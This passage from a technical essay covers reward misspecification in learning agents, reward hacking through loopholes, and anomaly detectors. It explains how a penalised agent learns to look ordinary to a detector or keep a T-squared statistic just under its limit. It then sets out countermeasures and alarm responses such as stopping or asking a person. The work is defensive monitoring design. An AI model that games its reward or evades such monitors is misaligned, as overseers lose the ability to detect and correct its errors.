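Suppose an agent chooses the best of 1,000 familiar options. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the designed reward adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chosen option has an average true reward of 2.9. With a perfect reward, the average would be 3.2, so the errors do little harm.

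Suppose one familiar option in 1,000 contains a loophole, such as a shelf where the scanner counts each parcel twice, and that loopholes earn the highest designed reward. An agent with 1,000 options has a 63% chance of finding at least one loophole, and if it finds any, it will choose one. With 10,000 options, it almost always finds one. A designer who checked 100 random options would probably find none.

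The data set shaped like a box with a hole is a mild example. At the point chosen inside the learned boundary, the network predicted −4.8, but the true value was about −4.1. Another point inside the boundary had a better true value, about −4.4. The error was at most 0.14 on the other seven data sets, but a smooth function of two variables leaves little room for loopholes.

Training against a detector can also make the detector less reliable. Penalising an agent for distance teaches it to keep the measured distance low, which it can do by finding bad behaviour that the detector measures as ordinary. The low share of outliers in InfoRM's penalised runs is weak evidence that hacking fell, because the penalty acts on the same distance. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence, since the penalty did not use them.

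Designers have several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Monitor groups of states.** With one retained component, an agent could keep T-squared at 6 on every step without crossing the limit of 6.6. In normal operation T-squared averages 1 and exceeds 6 only about 1.4% of the time, so an average over 25 steps would expose the agent. A test for unusually low variation could also detect an agent that keeps returning to the same shelf.
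- **Optimise less.** If the agent chooses at random from the best 1% of its options, it picks a loophole at most 10% of the time, however large the error. In the example without loopholes, this lowers the average true reward from 2.9 to about 2.4.
- **Keep one detector out of training.** The agent cannot learn directly to evade a detector that never affects its reward. This protection weakens if the designer repeatedly adjusts the training until that detector stops raising alarms.
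- **Check outcomes independently.** People can inspect the episodes with the highest rewards, including those that raised no alarm. This corresponds to testing a plant's product in a laboratory, and it is the only one of these measures that can reveal an error at the centre of the reference data.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models can also help, as long as the models do not all make the same mistake, which they often do when trained on the same human preferences.

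### Responding to an alarm

A plant normally has a reaction plan for alarms. The operator can look for the cause, correct it, or keep the suspect batch apart from good material. An agent may have only seconds to respond, and the harm from an error such as a collision can't be contained afterwards. Its main options are to stop, ask a person, switch to a fallback controller or continue more cautiously.

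False alarms do much more harm under some of these options than under others. If the warehouse robot checks its state once a second during an eight-hour shift, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 29 false alarms.

| Response | Assumed delay per alarm | Time lost per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until a person restarts the robot | 10 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Ask a person and wait for the answer | 1 minute | 29 minutes |
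| Use a slower fallback controller | 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Slow down briefly | 5 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

The least disruptive response is not always useful. Slowing down gives the robot more time to avoid a collision, but if its reward is wrong it will still pursue the wrong goal. A fallback controller has the same problem if it optimises the same reward, as in the particle accelerator example. Stopping avoids this, but it can be dangerous if the robot is blocking a fire exit. A person who is asked 29 unnecessary questions in a shift may start approving everything without looking.

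Whether a response is worthwhile also depends on what fraction of alarms are genuine. Suppose the reward is dangerously wrong on one step in 10,000 and the detector catches 80% of those steps. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 7% of alarms are genuine. A response that always prevents the harm is then worthwhile if the harm would be at least 14 times as large as the loss from responding.

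An agent that plans for the worst plausible reward needs a default, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two that resemble options in the table. If every possible reward assigns 0 to the starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. If every possible reward assigns 0 to the average training behaviour, the robot tries to behave as it did in training. The second default worked best in their preliminary test, probably because the test maps still allowed routes like those in training.

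The two charts can also help the robot choose how to respond. When only T-squared raises an alarm, the features are extreme but keep their usual relation, so moving cautiously back towards familiar values may be enough. A high SPE means that rewards which agreed on the reference data may now disagree. A person's judgement is then more useful, and the robot should ask for it if waiting is safe.

If the person says that the robot must not carry heavy loads at high speed, the designer should correct the reward. Adding the state to the reference data would stop the alarm, but the reward would still favor speed.
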